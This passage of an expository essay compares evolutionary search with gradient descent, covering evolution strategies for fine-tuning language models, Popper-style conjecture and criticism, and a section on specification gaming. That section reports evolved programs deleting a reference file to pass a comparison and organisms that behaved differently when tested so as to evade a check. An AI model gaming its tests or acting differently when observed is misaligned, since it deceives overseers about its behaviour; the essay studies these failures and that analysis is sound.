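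This is good evidence that generated variety can help agents with new tasks, much as varying the coin's position helped in CoinRun. However, the test tasks recombined the same kinds of objects, movements and goals that appeared in training. The experiment does not show how the agents would cope with something the task generator could not produce, and engineers still have to decide what the generator can vary.

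Kumar and colleagues suggest that open-ended training might give large models better-organised representations. They mention POET and OMNI as possible inspirations. OMNI uses a language model to choose tasks that are both interesting and learnable. In 2025 they knew of no established way to combine open-ended training with gradient training at the scale of large models.

### Evolving the weights of a language model

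Evolutionary algorithms called *evolution strategies* can also train the language model itself, by trying different weights. Companies usually do the later stages of training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to models with up to eight billion parameters. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model and added different random noise to all the weights of each copy. Every copy answered the same questions and received a total reward. They then shifted the original weights θ to

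θ + α × (1/N) Σₙ Zₙεₙ,

where N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Zₙ measures how far its reward was above or below average, and α sets the size of the step. If raising a weight goes with high rewards and lowering it goes with low ones, the weight rises. No copy replaces the original, and even the bad copies contribute, because they show which changes to avoid.

The main test was a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the model might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for instance as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies beat two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with three billion parameters from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best reinforcement learning result was 32.5 per cent. For the smallest Llama model, the scores were much closer, at 16.8 and 14.5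 per cent. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same evolution strategies settings for all of them, so the tuning did not favour their method.

Artificial evolution suits rewards that are hard to divide among individual words, and it saves memory because it doesn't need to compute gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it for a reward that depends on two separate outputs, the model's answer to a question and its answer about its own knowledge.

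Higher Countdown scores are not evidence about gaps in the training data, because both methods used the same kind of puzzle and a better score could mean only that evolution strategies made more progress on it. Evolution strategies do have a different inductive bias. They improve the average reward of many altered copies of a network, which favours weights that still work after small changes. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this produced networks that were more robust to changes in their weights, but it remains to be shown that such networks also cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

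### Exploiting the score

Selection favours whatever gets a high score, even if it is not what the designers wanted. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected dozens of examples from researchers. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast movement evolved tall bodies that fell over, which briefly made them very fast. In another project, an algorithm had to repair a program so that its output matched a reference file. One evolved version of the program deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison found no difference.

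A third example involved simulated organisms that copied themselves. The researcher wanted to stop them from evolving faster copying, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved not to copy when they received the test environment's inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment. The test had created a gap between the input distributions of the two environments, and selection favoured organisms that behaved differently in each.

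These failures differ from goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent learned a substitute goal. Here the score was wrong for some candidates, and the search found them. A better search can make the problem worse because it tries more unusual candidates, and flaws in the score often appear among those.

Earle and colleagues may have found a recent case when they gave their AI selectors many different personalities. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the pictures in the collection were busy, mostly grey patterns with no recognisable subject. These were almost absent in other versions of the experiment, yet the collections with the most personalities scored highest for variety of meaning. Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial images, which people design to fool a network, and suggest that they might satisfy several selectors at once, with each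 interpreting them differently. To test this, they propose describing the same picture repeatedly and measuring how much the descriptions vary.

Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies exploited rewards less than reinforcement learning did. They attribute this to the requirement that a whole group of altered models score well, which is harder to achieve with a trick than a high score for a single model. That requirement should eliminate tricks that depend on very precise weights, but not those that almost every altered copy can perform, such as deleting a reference file.

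### Conjecture and criticism

A philosophical argument gives a deeper reason to expect more from evolution than from gradient descent. Karl Popper argued that scientists guess theories rather than derive them from observations, then try to prove them wrong and keep the ones that survive. The physicist David Deutsch added that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning its details can't be changed without spoiling it. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, but another god or emotion would have explained it equally well. The modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the geometry leaves little room for changes.

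Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, distinguishes two ways of producing knowledge. Deep learning gradually fits a flexible model to data, while science and evolutionary algorithms make conjectures and reject those that fail. Elton claims that only conjecture and criticism can find good explanations, and that deep learning will therefore never achieve some forms of extrapolation.

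The experiments support the view that criticism is important, but not this way of dividing the methods. Woolley and Stanley's algorithm varied and rejected candidates for 30,000 generations and still produced a patchwork. Evolution strategies average information from good and bad candidates instead of rejecting any outright, so in that respect they are more like gradient descent than Popper's account of science.

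Fitting can also produce rules. Nanda and colleagues' network learned through gradient descent to add numbers by combining angles, a method whose steps depend closely on one another. Someone who agrees with Elton could reply that this is a rule for 113 symbols and not an explanation of anything in the world. That distinction is fair, but the result still weakens the claim about extrapolation, because the rule gave correct answers that the network could not have copied from nearby examples.

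FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are closer to what Popper described, because a language model generates conjectures and an evaluator tests them. But the language model was trained by gradient descent on existing text, so the conjectures come from the process that supposedly can't produce good ones. And a program that passes every test need not explain anything. In work related to cap sets, it was the FunSearch researchers who noticed a symmetry in one of the evolved programs, recognised that it was useful, and used it to find better solutions.

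Elton also proposes measuring how much a model has to change to fit new data. The Picbreeder skull does well by that standard, because changing a single weight can open its mouth. Elton suggests using the length of the shortest program that would make the necessary change. Nobody can calculate that length exactly in general, so researchers would need an approximation. They could apply the measure to any model, whether evolution or gradient descent produced it.

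Scientific criticism has another advantage over a fixed score, which is that scientists can look for new evidence where their theories disagree. Neither an evolutionary algorithm nor gradient descent can do this with fixed data, but either could use new evidence if a person or an automatic evaluator supplied it.
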